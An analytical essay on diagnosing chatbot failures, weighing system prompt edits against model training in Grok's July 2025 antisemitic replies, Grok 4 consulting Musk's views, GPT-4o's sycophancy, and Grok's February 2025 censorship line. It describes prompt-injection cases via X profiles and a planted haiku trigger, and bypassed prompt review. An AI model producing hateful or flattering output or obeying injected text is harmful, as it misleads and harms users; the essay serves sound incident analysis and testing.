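
Two of those eight lines could plausibly have contributed. One was an instruction that if any news, backstory or world event was related to a post, "you must mention it". The other described Grok as "maximally based", internet slang for unapologetically outspoken. xAI didn't say whether it had tested these lines and found no effect, or had found an effect too small to list.

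The published list of instructions may not be an exact copy of what Grok received. The statement gives the first operative line in two forms, "You tell like it is" and "You tell it like it is", and later quotes an instruction to "follow the tone and context" that appears nowhere in the list. These slips suggest that somebody retyped parts of the text, though they are unlikely to have much effect on a model's behavior.

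### Why suspicion fell on the published line

Before 12 July, nobody outside xAI could have named the deprecated instructions, but the public prompt contained an obvious possible cause of the replies. On 6 July xAI had told Grok that it should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were "well substantiated". Another new line told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

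The update's date and subject both seemed to fit the behaviour. NPR wrote on 9 July that the behaviour "appeared to stem from" this update. On 10 July Willison said his best guess was that the two lines were the root of the problem. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people".

The company removed the line on the evening of the outburst, which added to the suspicion because it looked like an admission. But a company in a crisis will remove anything that might be responsible, before it knows what is. Grok also seemed to confirm the theory when it wrote that "Elon's recent tweaks just dialed down the woke filters". The Forward warned that the chatbot might only be inferring what a correct answer would look like, and it could have drawn on press coverage of those tweaks, which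 had been running since Monday.

Some observers had doubts from the start. The Verge's article of 7 July noted that xAI might have made other, unpublished changes. *No Grok No* called the line "pretty innocuous" and expressed doubt that it alone could have caused such behaviour. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who had worked at Twitter, told Engadget in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a more likely explanation. He said that relying on one system prompt to prevent Nazi rhetoric would be like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape.

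xAI's explanation then blamed text that had never been in the public prompt. Willison corrected his post the same day. The published line and the first operative line are easy to confuse, since one concerns claims that are politically incorrect and the other concerns people who are politically correct. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* apparently did confuse them, because it summarises xAI's explanation as if the published line had been among the deprecated instructions.

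The timeline suggests that the published line wasn't enough to cause the antisemitic replies by itself. About 31 hours passed between its appearance in the public prompt and the upstream update, and the neutral replies to Polish users on Monday fall within that period. If the line alone could make Grok praise Hitler, one of the bot's many users would probably have seen this happen before Tuesday. This argument assumes that the line went live on X at about the time xAI published it, which outsiders can't confirm.

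The published line, which permitted politically incorrect claims, may also have contributed to the replies. On 8 July Grok presumably had both that line and the instruction not to fear giving offence, which push in a similar direction. xAI doesn't mention the published line in its statement, even to rule it out. If xAI left the line in place throughout its ablations, they couldn't have shown what it contributed.

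Wyatt Walls, whom *No Grok No* quotes, pointed to another, much larger edit to the public prompt two days before the outburst. It removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about posts on X and web search results. Removing the warning about X posts would make Grok more "susceptible to existing X user posts", which is how xAI described the fault. The deprecated instructions may have caused harm partly because that warning was gone.

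The Hollywood replies are a problem for both theories. *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* (Ha, 2025) described them on 6 July, and The Verge places them before xAI published the new line. A user had asked Grok to complete a vague post about how films become hard to enjoy "once you know", and Grok supplied the complaint that Hollywood promotes "anti-white stereotypes". Another user then asked whether a particular group was responsible, and Grok named Jewish executives.

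Grok produced an antisemitic stereotype at least once, with some leading from a user, more than a day before the deprecated instructions were added. The model, its sources or an earlier unpublished change had already made this possible. The instructions of 7 July may have made an occasional failure frequent, which is a weaker claim than the one xAI made.

### What the return of the line can show

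xAI restored the permission to be politically incorrect within days, as *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler* reports. At first sight this is a useful test. The wording returned, the reports of its return describe no new wave of Hitler worship, and so the wording was harmless.

The difficulty is that almost everything else had changed. On 8 July the bot was running on Grok 3, according to Czopek, although 80,000 Hours mentions evidence that xAI had quietly introduced a newer model over the weekend. By mid-July, Grok 4 was in use. xAI had also deleted the deprecated instructions, rebuilt the surrounding software, added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis", and said it would block hate speech before Grok posted.

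It is unclear which prompts contained the permission. The Decoder found it in Grok 4's prompt after xAI had removed it from Grok 3's. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found it in the published text after the update of 15 July, but BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* says the same update appeared to remove it. Both could be right, because xAI keeps several prompt files for different versions and surfaces, and the reporters may have read different ones. Willison links to separate edits of two of these files.

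The line's return is therefore evidence only against the strongest version of the first theory, that those words would make any Grok model produce Nazi rhetoric under any conditions. We can learn little from it about how they affected Grok 3 on 8 July, when they appeared alongside eleven extra instructions.

### Replies that nobody had asked for

The historian Angus Johnston said the explanations from xAI and Musk were "easily falsified". His reason, quoted by TechCrunch, was that one of the most widely shared antisemitic exchanges was "initiated by Grok with no previous bigoted posting in the thread", and that Grok persisted while several users objected.

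The Steinberg replies are an example of what he meant. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s New and Improved AI Tool Is Spouting Antisemitic Hate* reports that a user had asked Grok only to identify someone in a video. Grok gave a name, described the flood posts and then brought up the surname without being asked. Engadget also reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

This is a serious objection to Musk's version, in which Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". His description fits the Stancil posts well, since users had to work around an initial refusal, and it fits the MechaHitler name, which a user supplied. But it doesn't explain why Grok answered a request for a name with an antisemitic remark. Messing thought Musk had a point about manipulation but that it didn't fully explain the pro-Nazi replies.

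xAI's longer explanation is harder to refute, because it involves more than echoing. The line about giving offence applies whether or not anyone in the thread is bigoted. The company also said that the instructions led Grok to offer "unethical or controversial opinions" in order to be engaging, and a remark about a surname could be an example. The instruction to mention any related backstory may explain why Grok went beyond the name and described the flood posts.

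Grok might still have echoed posts it found through search. Steinberg's posts had angered many people on X, and some of them may have made the same remark about the surname before Grok did. If Grok's search retrieved those posts, it could have copied a sentiment that was absent from the thread Johnston saw. In its summary, xAI describes Grok as susceptible to "existing X user posts", which could include search results, but in its technical details it discusses only posts in the same thread.

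Grok's persistence under criticism is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that it was matching the tone of the thread. A bot that matched only its critics' tone should have softened, but the thread also included Grok's own earlier replies. It may have continued in their manner, as Bing Chat apparently did.

Johnston's example shows that it is incomplete to explain the incident as bad users making a compliant bot say bad things. To find out how much this explanation leaves out, xAI would have to count the antisemitic replies Grok wrote when neither the thread nor the posts it retrieved contained antisemitism. Outsiders can't make that count, since xAI deleted many of the replies and never published what Grok had retrieved.

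### Grading the account

The parts of xAI's account differ a good deal in how far outsiders can check them.

| What xAI said | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The bot posted hateful replies on 8 July, and xAI disabled it that afternoon | Documented | Many people saw and copied the replies before xAI removed them |
| The behaviour began after an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July | Plausible | The Polish replies fit, but xAI published no log |
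| No other service using Grok had the fault | Plausible | *No Grok No* knew of no reports of it in the private app, where it would have been harder to notice |
| Deprecated instructions entered the prompt | Plausible | One of them matches a prompt that xAI published in May |
| This was an accident | Uncheckable | xAI published neither the code nor its history |
| Three particular lines were responsible | Plausible as a mechanism, uncheckable as a measurement | The lines suit many of the replies, but xAI gave no test results |
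| The update was independent of the language model | Uncheckable | xAI published no record of which model the bot was using |
| Deleting the instructions resolved the fault | Uncheckable | xAI reported a successful retest without figures and changed other things too |

Outsiders could check some of the parts of xAI's account that they currently can't if someone could compel the company to produce its records. The history of the upstream code would show whether the update was an accident, and the saved prompts would show what Grok had received. Twenty members of Congress wrote to ask how the incident had happened. Stancil publicly invited lawyers to sue X, partly for discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents.

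The list of instructions is probably genuine. It includes the sentence about being "extremely skeptical" and the warning against blind deference to mainstream authority, which were both in the prompts that xAI released on 15 May. A company inventing a cause could have copied them, but it would have had little reason to include so many lines that it then said were not to blame. The published prompts don't corroborate the first operative line, which Willison found was absent from their history.

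If the list is genuine, the word "deprecated" complicates xAI's account, because it suggests that the company had used these instructions before. If it had used them on X, the bot had answered the public under them without praising Hitler, or at least without anyone noticing. Either xAI had only tried them internally, as 80,000 Hours assumes when it calls them a shelved version, or something else had changed since, such as the model or the instructions to treat X posts with caution.

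Musk's later comments also make it harder to treat the instructions as the whole cause. According to 80,000 Hours, he announced a few hours after the bot returned that xAI was giving up on finding a better system prompt. Several hours of trying had not produced one that avoided both the MechaHitler behaviour and the left-leaning answers he disliked. xAI would have had less reason to look for a new prompt if deleting eleven stray lines had fully restored an acceptable bot.

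## Separating the prompt from the model and other causes

Removing lines from a prompt shows how each line affects one model, but it can't show whether another model would have misbehaved under the same prompt. To determine how much the model itself contributed to the incident, investigators need a crossed test, in which they run both the old and new prompts on two models and compare the four failure rates.

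### Four failure rates

Suppose that Quill, the invented ferry bot, starts insulting people after its operator rewrites the prompt. The operator has saved that week's threads and generates 1,000 replies with each combination of prompt and model. Quill runs on model A, and model B comes from another company. These numbers are invented:

| | Old prompt | New prompt | Effect of the new prompt | 95% interval |
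|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5% | 12% | 11.5 points | 9.4 to 13.6 |
| Model B | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.1 points | −0.5 to 0.7 |

Model A's failure rate rises from 0.5 to 12 percent when only the prompt changes, so the new prompt is the trigger. Under the same new prompt, model B fails one-twentieth as often, so something about model A, most likely its training, is also part of the cause. The operator could not have found this weakness by testing with the old prompt, because both models failed equally often under it.

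The failure can't be split into one share caused by the prompt and another caused by the model. Restoring the old prompt would remove 11.5 of the 12 points, and switching to model B would remove 11.4. These add up to far more than 12 because either fix is enough by itself.

If model B also failed 12 percent of the time with the new prompt, the operator would have less reason to blame model A's training. If model A failed 12 percent of the time with both the old and new prompts, the rewrite would not have caused the failures.

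If the operator updated the model at about the same time as the prompt, the best choice for model B is the previous version of model A. A competitor's model can show whether a differently trained model would also have failed, but a low failure rate might come partly from a filter on its output. Both models also need to receive the same threads and search results.

Only some prompt effects carry over from one model to another. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) tested 10 prompts on each of 12 models and found that about 12 percent of the variation in originality came from particular pairings of prompt and model, beyond the average effect of each. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found an effect that did carry over between GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3, although their political leanings differed. Both tended to give answers further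 from neutral when questions were built from a template than when a language model wrote them.

### Bicking's objection

Before xAI explained the antisemitic replies of July 2025, the software developer Ian Bicking argued that it was "very credulous" to blame a system prompt update. He wrote that other models "can't be pushed into racism, Nazism, and ideating rape with a system prompt ...". Willison, who quoted him, called the point astute. He added that even if the prompt had unlocked the behaviour, that suggested xAI took a much looser approach to model safety than other companies.

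Bicking's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. In the invented example, the new prompt can't make model B produce insults, but it still triggered them in model A. If he is right about other models, that is evidence that Grok's training contributed, but it doesn't rule out the prompt as a cause. Willison's version of the argument is better.

There is some evidence that similar instructions can have different effects in different chatbots. According to Willison, ChatGPT's system prompt in April 2025 told GPT-4o to "match the user’s vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". This resembles one of the three lines that xAI blamed, which told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, but nobody seems to have reported anything like Grok's Hitler posts from ChatGPT. The comparison is loose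 because ChatGPT's prompt apparently had no line about offending people, and ChatGPT mostly answered people in private instead of joining public arguments.

Grok was also still easy to steer into antisemitic output after xAI had removed the deprecated lines from the bot on X. Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt ‘White Nationalist Tone’ During Experiment* describes how a CNN reporter got Grok 4 to produce an antisemitic rant by asking for a white nationalist tone. CNN repeated the experiment several times over several days, until Grok stopped responding in the same way. The experiment is weak evidence of what the deprecated lines did to Grok 3, because the request came from a user and the model was newer. But it suggests that xAI had not trained Grok 4 to refuse such requests reliably.

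Later testing found large differences between companies. *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* (Swindle, 2026) reports on an index from the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. The index ranked Claude first and Grok last among six models. However, recognising antisemitism is a different skill from declining to write it, and the index appeared half a year after the July incident.

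A small prompt edit can also shift the views of models other than Grok. Kröger and Barkett detectably changed the answers of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 by adding one sentence to a short prompt, though the changes were much milder than praise for Hitler. Most models have probably learned material that could produce something worse. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that Grok's toxic replies didn't surprise him, because companies initially train language models on unfiltered online data. Later training is supposed to keep that material out of the answers, but some companies may do this more thoroughly than others.

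Training can't be the whole explanation either, because something must have triggered a weakness that had existed for months. Engadget pointed out that a flaw in the training data wouldn't explain why Grok became so antisemitic after a single update.

### What "independent of the model" can mean

xAI's statement of 12 July said that the upstream code update was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok". KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the passage. Read narrowly, it means that the update did not change the model's weights. That could well be true.

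The narrow claim doesn't support the broader reading that the model was not at fault. In the invented example, the operator could truthfully say that the rewrite was independent of model A, even though model A would still be failing 20 times as often as model B. The Decoder gave roughly the broader reading when it summarised the statement as blaming a faulty system prompt "rather than the underlying language model".

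xAI's own first response mentioned training. In a post quoted by JTA's *The antisemitic spree by Elon Musk's Grok xAI makes it clear* (2025), the company said that users' reports let it "update the model where training could be improved". This is only slight evidence that xAI thought the model was at fault, because the company wrote it before finishing its investigation and the wording is general. The reply about Hollywood executives, which came before the upstream update, is stronger evidence.

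Nobody seems to have published a crossed test of the July fault, but one study has varied the prompt and another has varied the model. The New York Times changed the prompt through the API and found that the answers shifted, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared models by running the same scripted conversations about abortion on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 that July, with 50 conversations for each political identity that the simulated user adopted. The two models differed in what they answered and in which kinds of user got an answer. The author stresses that the data can't show whether xAI intended this.

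The same audit followed its abortion questions with one on gun control, and only Grok 4.3's answers mirrored the political identity that the user had shown on abortion. A model that carries over such cues from one subject to another might respond more strongly than its competitors to an instruction to match a thread's tone, but the audit didn't test such an instruction, and Grok 4.3 appeared long after the July incident.

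Outsiders could have run the crossed test between 12 July 2025, when xAI published the deprecated instructions, and at least early February 2026, when Grok 3 was still answering queries. They would have needed to add the instructions to Grok's published prompt, supply a set of hostile threads, and compare Grok 3 with models from other companies. The result would have been approximate, because the API version of Grok 3 may have differed from the bot on X. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* reports that Grok 3 can no longer be queried, so probably only xAI could run the test now.

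### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

A company can often suppress a fault, whatever its cause, by adding a line to the prompt. xAI did this with Grok 4 within days of the model's launch on 9 July 2025.

In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reports paying for an account and asking, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." Grok's visible reasoning described the topic as controversial, then showed a search of X for posts by Elon Musk containing the words Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The reasoning also included the statement that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and Grok answered "Israel". At least two other people saw the same kind of search. For another user, Grok searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine".

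Grok searched for Musk's views on some subjects but not others. The Decoder reports that it did so for abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, among other subjects, but not for a question about the best type of mango. An Agence France-Presse report published on SpaceDaily describes a question about New York's mayoral election. Grok studied polls, searched Musk's posts and found that he hadn't mentioned the race, but still said that one candidate's plan for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision".

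Willison looked for an instruction to consult Musk, the most obvious explanation, but found none. Grok readily gave him its system prompt, which included an instruction to search for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. He also asked for the full instructions for its search tool, and they didn't mention Musk either. A chatbot can reproduce its prompt incompletely, so Grok may have left out a line. But the prompt allowed Grok to discuss its instructions when a user explicitly asked, which suggested to Willison that xAI wasn't trying to hide them.

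His best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, so it turned to Musk's views when asked for its own. Rewording the question supported this. When he asked "Who should one support" instead of "Who do you support", Grok produced a long reply with a table of arguments from both sides instead of the one-word answer he had requested. A standing instruction to follow Musk on controversial subjects should have applied to both versions, since the subject was the same, whereas his explanation depends on how Grok interprets a question about itself.

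On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation: when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring responses to come from Grok's independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The company had also promised to fix the model itself, so it evidently regarded the prompt edit as a way to control a tendency in the model.

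The old prompt may still have contributed, because it began by identifying the model as "Grok 4 built by xAI". Deleting "built by xAI" and repeating the question would have shown whether the behavior depended on those words. Even if it did, the line would have been a condition for the fault, and there is no sign that an edit to the prompt triggered it.

After xAI withdrew its February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump, Grok's answers reportedly stayed softened. So even if undoing a prompt change doesn't fix the behavior, the prompt may still have been the cause.

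### GPT-4o's flattery

The GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 shows how a successful prompt repair can mislead even the people who make it. After OpenAI edited the system prompt that Sunday night, its employee Aidan McLaughlin, who blamed the original system message, announced that the company had "found an antidote".

Willison published a comparison of the two prompts extracted from ChatGPT. The old one told ChatGPT to match the user's "vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison's post at first presented the "vibe" line as the cause of the flattery, but he later added that OpenAI had said it was not the cause and that the edit was a temporary workaround. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt long before the fault appeared.

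If they were right, ordinary use of ChatGPT had already supplied part of a crossed test:

- The earlier model with the "vibe" line caused no comparable outcry before the update.
- The updated model with the same line flattered people to excess.
- The updated model with the new prompt did better, according to OpenAI, which gave no figures.

The trouble began with the new model while the line stayed the same, which is good evidence that the model update triggered the trouble. The line may still have contributed, because the updated model might have responded to it more strongly than the earlier one did. To check, OpenAI would have had to run the updated model on the old prompt with only that line removed, and it reported no such test.

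OpenAI explained the training fault in two posts. On 29 April, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to refine both its training and its system prompts, so that post alone doesn't show which was responsible. In a longer post on 2 May, it said that the update had combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

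OpenAI called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". Testing the combination would be expensive, because OpenAI would need to train more versions of the model, each without one of the changes. The evidence that the updated model caused the problem is therefore much stronger than the evidence for this explanation of how it did so. OpenAI also said that stored information about a user had made flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

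The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Their approval was a poor safeguard, because the model had learned to produce responses that users approved of. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery at that stage and released the update anyway.

Sean Goedecke compares this incident with Grok's. On his reading, OpenAI wanted a model that made people feel good, Musk wanted a more right-wing one, and each got more of this than intended. A company can pursue such an aim through both training and the prompt, so it may change both within a short period. Investigators should therefore ask about model updates even when they have found a suspicious edit to the prompt.

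### Text that other people put in the prompt

Some of the text a model receives comes from strangers. In August 2026, users of X put false accusations against Musk and a call for his assassination in their profiles, then asked Grok to repeat the profiles' contents. Grok publicly repeated the text word for word. X quickly removed the posts and banned some of the accounts, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports.

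Grok blamed a "prompt-injection glitch", and the article calls the method a classic form of indirect injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model processes. The article's examples don't fit that description well, because the profiles contained accusations and slogans, while the instruction to repeat them came openly from the user. Grok seems to have done what it was asked without checking whether the result was fit to publish. xAI made no formal statement, so the only official-sounding explanation came from the chatbot.

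A clearer case of injection occurred in February 2025, when Fabian Stelzer posted an invented word on X along with a request for a haiku about an AI product. According to Willison, Grok 3, which apparently searched X for every reply, then wrote the haiku whenever someone mentioned the word. The model was following an instruction in the retrieved post, even though the person asking the question had not requested a haiku.

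A system prompt can contain text that the operator didn't write. Willison notes that Grok's system prompt in late 2024 began with the user's name, handle and location. A user could therefore alter part of it by changing their display name. An extracted prompt shows what the model received, but investigators still need the template to know which words the operator wrote.

Retrieved sources are harder to assess than profiles because they needn't contain instructions or anything offensive. *No Grok No* quotes a user who noticed that Grok's political answers had shifted while its published prompts had not. She suspected the software that finds Grok's sources. Unpublished instructions could also explain what she saw, as the July incident soon showed. An investigator could tell these explanations apart by saving the retrieved sources and giving them to the model with each version of the prompt.

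The operator is still responsible for deciding which outside text the model receives and what it may publish. But in cases like the profile episode, searching the prompt's history for an edit that caused the incident would be a waste of time.

### Rival causes and how to separate them

These causes can occur together, so finding one does not rule out a prompt change. Users can check some of them by opening a new conversation or account. Other checks need access to the prompt, the search results or an older model.

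| Rival cause | Example | Observation that separates it from a prompt change |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | GPT-4o's flattery | The old prompt fails on the new model, and the new prompt works normally on the old model |
| Existing habit of the model | Grok 4's searches for Musk's views | The behaviour is present from the model's launch, under every version of the prompt, until a new line suppresses it |
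| Deliberate change inside the model | Golden Gate Claude, described by Platformer | The fixation continues when the system prompt is empty |
| Retrieved posts or pages | Grok 4 giving its surname as "MechaHitler" | The behaviour stops when search is off, with the prompt unchanged |
| Text supplied by users | The profile episode of August 2026 | Grok's words change when the profile changes, and a blank profile produces nothing similar |
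| Earlier turns in the conversation | Some of Bing Chat's hostile replies | The same question gets a normal answer in a new conversation |
| Stored information about the user | Some of GPT-4o's flattery | A new account with no stored information gets normal answers |
| Software that drops or alters text | Claude Code's deleted reasoning | Saved effective prompts differ although the template is the same |
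| More people looking for bad replies | Possible in any widely shared incident | The same questions, asked before and after the suspected date, fail equally often |

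## How faulty prompt changes reached users

In the four best-documented cases, faulty prompt changes got past the company's checks in different ways. In February 2025, an xAI employee edited Grok's prompt without asking anyone. In May, someone bypassed xAI's review, and in July, an update to other software restored old instructions. In April 2026, Anthropic tested and approved the line that made Claude Code worse.

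### The February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, and within days it was embarrassing its owner. It told users that Donald Trump deserved the death penalty and that Elon Musk was the biggest source of misinformation on X. xAI dealt with the death-penalty answers by adding a line to the system prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), and promised a permanent fix once it had found the cause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in *Grok Grok* that this "band-aid" failed if users varied the question even slightly.

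Over the weekend of 22 and 23 February, users noticed that Grok had become reluctant to name anyone as the biggest spreader of misinformation. One of them, known on X as Wyatt Walls, published screenshots of an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*.

*Så förklarade Grok sin censur av anklagelsen mot Elon Musk*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, contains a full exchange with Grok. The user asked for a name, then for every instruction in the system prompt. In its visible reasoning, Grok first drafted the answer "Elon Musk". It then wrote that the instruction excluded most of the sources it had found, while another instruction was to examine the establishment narrative critically. After several attempts to reconcile the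 two instructions, it replied that it could not give a definitive name.

The chatbot's account of its own prompt was fairly strong evidence in this case, though such accounts are usually weak. The user's question did not suggest the instruction, several people got the same text, and xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed it.

Babuschkin wrote that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*). According to eWeek, he also said that the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the line would help, and that code reviewers had missed it.

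Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked in response whether people could change Grok's system prompt without review. Babuschkin's statements leave this unclear. If reviewers missed the line, some kind of review existed. The Decoder reports that the oversight happened before a larger update went live, so the employee may have put the line in a batch of changes that a reviewer formally approved without reading closely enough to notice it.

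Mowshowitz did not accept Babuschkin's explanation that the employee had a poor grasp of the company's culture. He argued that a company is itself at fault if it lets a newcomer push a system prompt alone. He suspected that the employee had guessed what the leadership wanted, or that someone senior had demanded an immediate fix, but he had no direct evidence of either. A simpler reason to doubt Babuschkin's explanation is that xAI had just shown its staff that they could deal with an embarrassing answer by adding a sentence to suppress it. xAI had added the death-penalty line to the prompt on about 21 February, and the employee did much the same thing a day or two later.

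Babuschkin said xAI reversed the edit as soon as people pointed it out. The exchange in Elektroniktidningen gives the time as 3:41 a.m. Pacific on Sunday 23 February. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) reproduced the behaviour once, but found Grok mentioning Trump again by Sunday morning. xAI did not say when the edit went live. It probably lasted a day or two, and certainly less than a week if it went live after Grok 3's launch.

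Removing the line seems to have worked at first. Nolan reported on 24 February that he asked Grok the same questions and it answered that Musk "amplifies disinformation". By 13 April, however, The Decoder found both Grok 2 and Grok 3 saying that it was difficult to identify the largest source, even when the reporter rephrased the question. Nolan's result suggests that the answers recovered and that something else softened them in the following weeks, although The Decoder later wrote that they had "remained softened" after xAI removed the instruction. Both models changed in the same way, so the cause was more likely something they shared, such as search software or unpublished instructions, than the retraining of either one. This evidence is only a handful of answers, though, and xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed.

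### Four checks and how they failed

| Incident | Check that existed | Why it failed | How long the change was live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Code review | An employee asked nobody for confirmation, and reviewers missed the line | Probably a day or two; xAI gave no start time |
| Grok, May 2025 | Code review for prompt changes | Someone circumvented it | From 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, probably for less than 30 hours; xAI gave no end time |
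| Grok, July 2025 | Tests of the model and of the assembled bot | An update to other software added old instructions, and any tests xAI ran on it missed the effect | 16 hours |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | Several weeks of internal testing | The evaluations did not detect the loss of quality | Four days |

xAI's word for the May failure, "circumvented", could describe several different things. Someone might have edited the live prompt directly, approved their own change, or used a permission meant for emergencies. Each of these would call for a different repair, but xAI gave no detail about how the edit slipped through, as VentureBeat pointed out at the time.

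xAI also promised in May to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". This implies that at least one person still could, almost three months after De Kraker had asked the question in public. In February Babuschkin had said that "the system is working as it should", because users had found the bad instruction and xAI had removed it. If the company took that view seriously, it had little reason to strengthen its internal checks. Renée DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, noted that May was the second time xAI had blamed an edit of this kind, and called for audit trails for the chatbot's outputs.

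Besides testing Claude Code's length limit too narrowly, Anthropic applied it to two older models, though it had written the limit for Opus 4.7. If the company had restricted it to Opus 4.7, fewer people would have received worse code.

### Why testing the model alone would miss the July fault

xAI's *Update on where has @grok been* describes two stages of testing before a new model reaches the bot on X. Staff first evaluate the model by itself, for what the company calls "raw intelligence and general hygiene". They then connect it to the bot's software and test the whole system, including the bot's system prompt and search tools, against the kinds of people who use X.

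Tests of the model alone could not have caught the July fault. According to xAI, the update did not change the model, so sending the same questions directly to it would have produced much the same results on 6 July and 8 July. The fault was in text that other software added to the model's input.

Tests of the complete bot could have caught the problem, provided that xAI ran them on this update and included some hostile threads. In its statement, xAI said in general terms that it tests changes to the bot before releasing them, but the detailed procedure it described starts with "a new version" of the model, and the 7 July update was not a new model. xAI has not said whether it skipped the full tests because nothing had triggered them, or ran them and missed the problem.

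Software testing researchers have suggested rules for when such tests should run. *CASPER* (2026) defines a language-model system as the model plus the surrounding "software scaffold", and treats a change to the system as the trigger for regression tests, which check that what used to work still does. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests that runs automatically whenever the model, prompt templates, search ranking or underlying documents change significantly. This list might still have missed the July update, which xAI described as a change to code, so it also needs to include the code that assembles the prompt.

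The tests also need a definition of failure, because a model can word the same answer differently each time. Which kinds of variation a company should accept is an open problem, according to *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026). Under the risk-based framework, testers compare new outputs with old ones for specific breaches, such as a weakened refusal or a new factual error, and ignore differences in wording.

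Tests of an assembled prompt can miss a fault if they assemble a different prompt from the one users get. A Claude Code software bug in March 2026 also changed the effective prompt, by repeatedly deleting the model's earlier reasoning. It passed human and automated code reviews, end-to-end tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff, partly because an unrelated change to how the product displayed the model's thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested builds meant for the public. A separate experiment on the company's internal servers also made the bug harder to reproduce.

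### A fingerprint of the assembled instructions

A prompt can change while its file stays the same. The operator of Quill, the invented ferry bot, withdrew the line "Match the tone of the thread" after complaints, but the engineer who switched it off left it in the program. Later, another engineer updates the code that fetches threads and accidentally switches the line back on.

On Monday the model received this:

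> You are Quill, a helpful assistant. Answer the post in at most two sentences. The thread so far: "Terminal is packed again." The post to answer: "@Quill is the 8:10 running?"

On Tuesday it receives this:

> You are Quill, a helpful assistant. Answer the post in at most two sentences. **Match the tone of the thread.** The thread so far: "Terminal is packed again." The post to answer: "@Quill is the 8:10 running?"

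Nobody edited the prompt file, so its history shows no change. A reviewer of the update would have seen changes to the code for fetching threads, but the withdrawn sentence might not have been among them.

A hash would reveal the difference. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a short code, or fingerprint. The same text always produces the same code, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. The operator can't simply hash the whole effective prompt, because every thread is different and so every fingerprint would be new. The software has to separate the fixed instructions from the rest:

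1. Assemble the effective prompt as usual, keeping track of which passages came from outside, such as the thread and the user's post.
2. Make a copy in which a standard placeholder replaces each outside passage.
3. Hash the copy and store the result with the time and the version of the model.
4. Look up the result in a list of approved fingerprints, and alert someone if it isn't there.

With invented codes, shortened to four characters, the record would look like this:

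| Text that the software hashes | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt file | 4e91 | 4e91 |
| The fixed instructions after assembly | b27c | 09fa |

The first reply after the update would trigger the alert. xAI's faulty July 2025 update went live at about 11 p.m., and the company says it noticed bad replies the next morning, so a fingerprint of the prompt could have exposed the change several hours earlier. It would also have recorded exactly when the prompt changed, which outsiders still can't establish for the February 2025 edit.

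The list of approved fingerprints can stay short. If Quill's template has three on/off settings, such as whether search is available, it has at most eight legitimate versions. The date and time also need a placeholder. Grok's February prompt apparently included the time to the minute, so without one, its fingerprint would have changed every minute.

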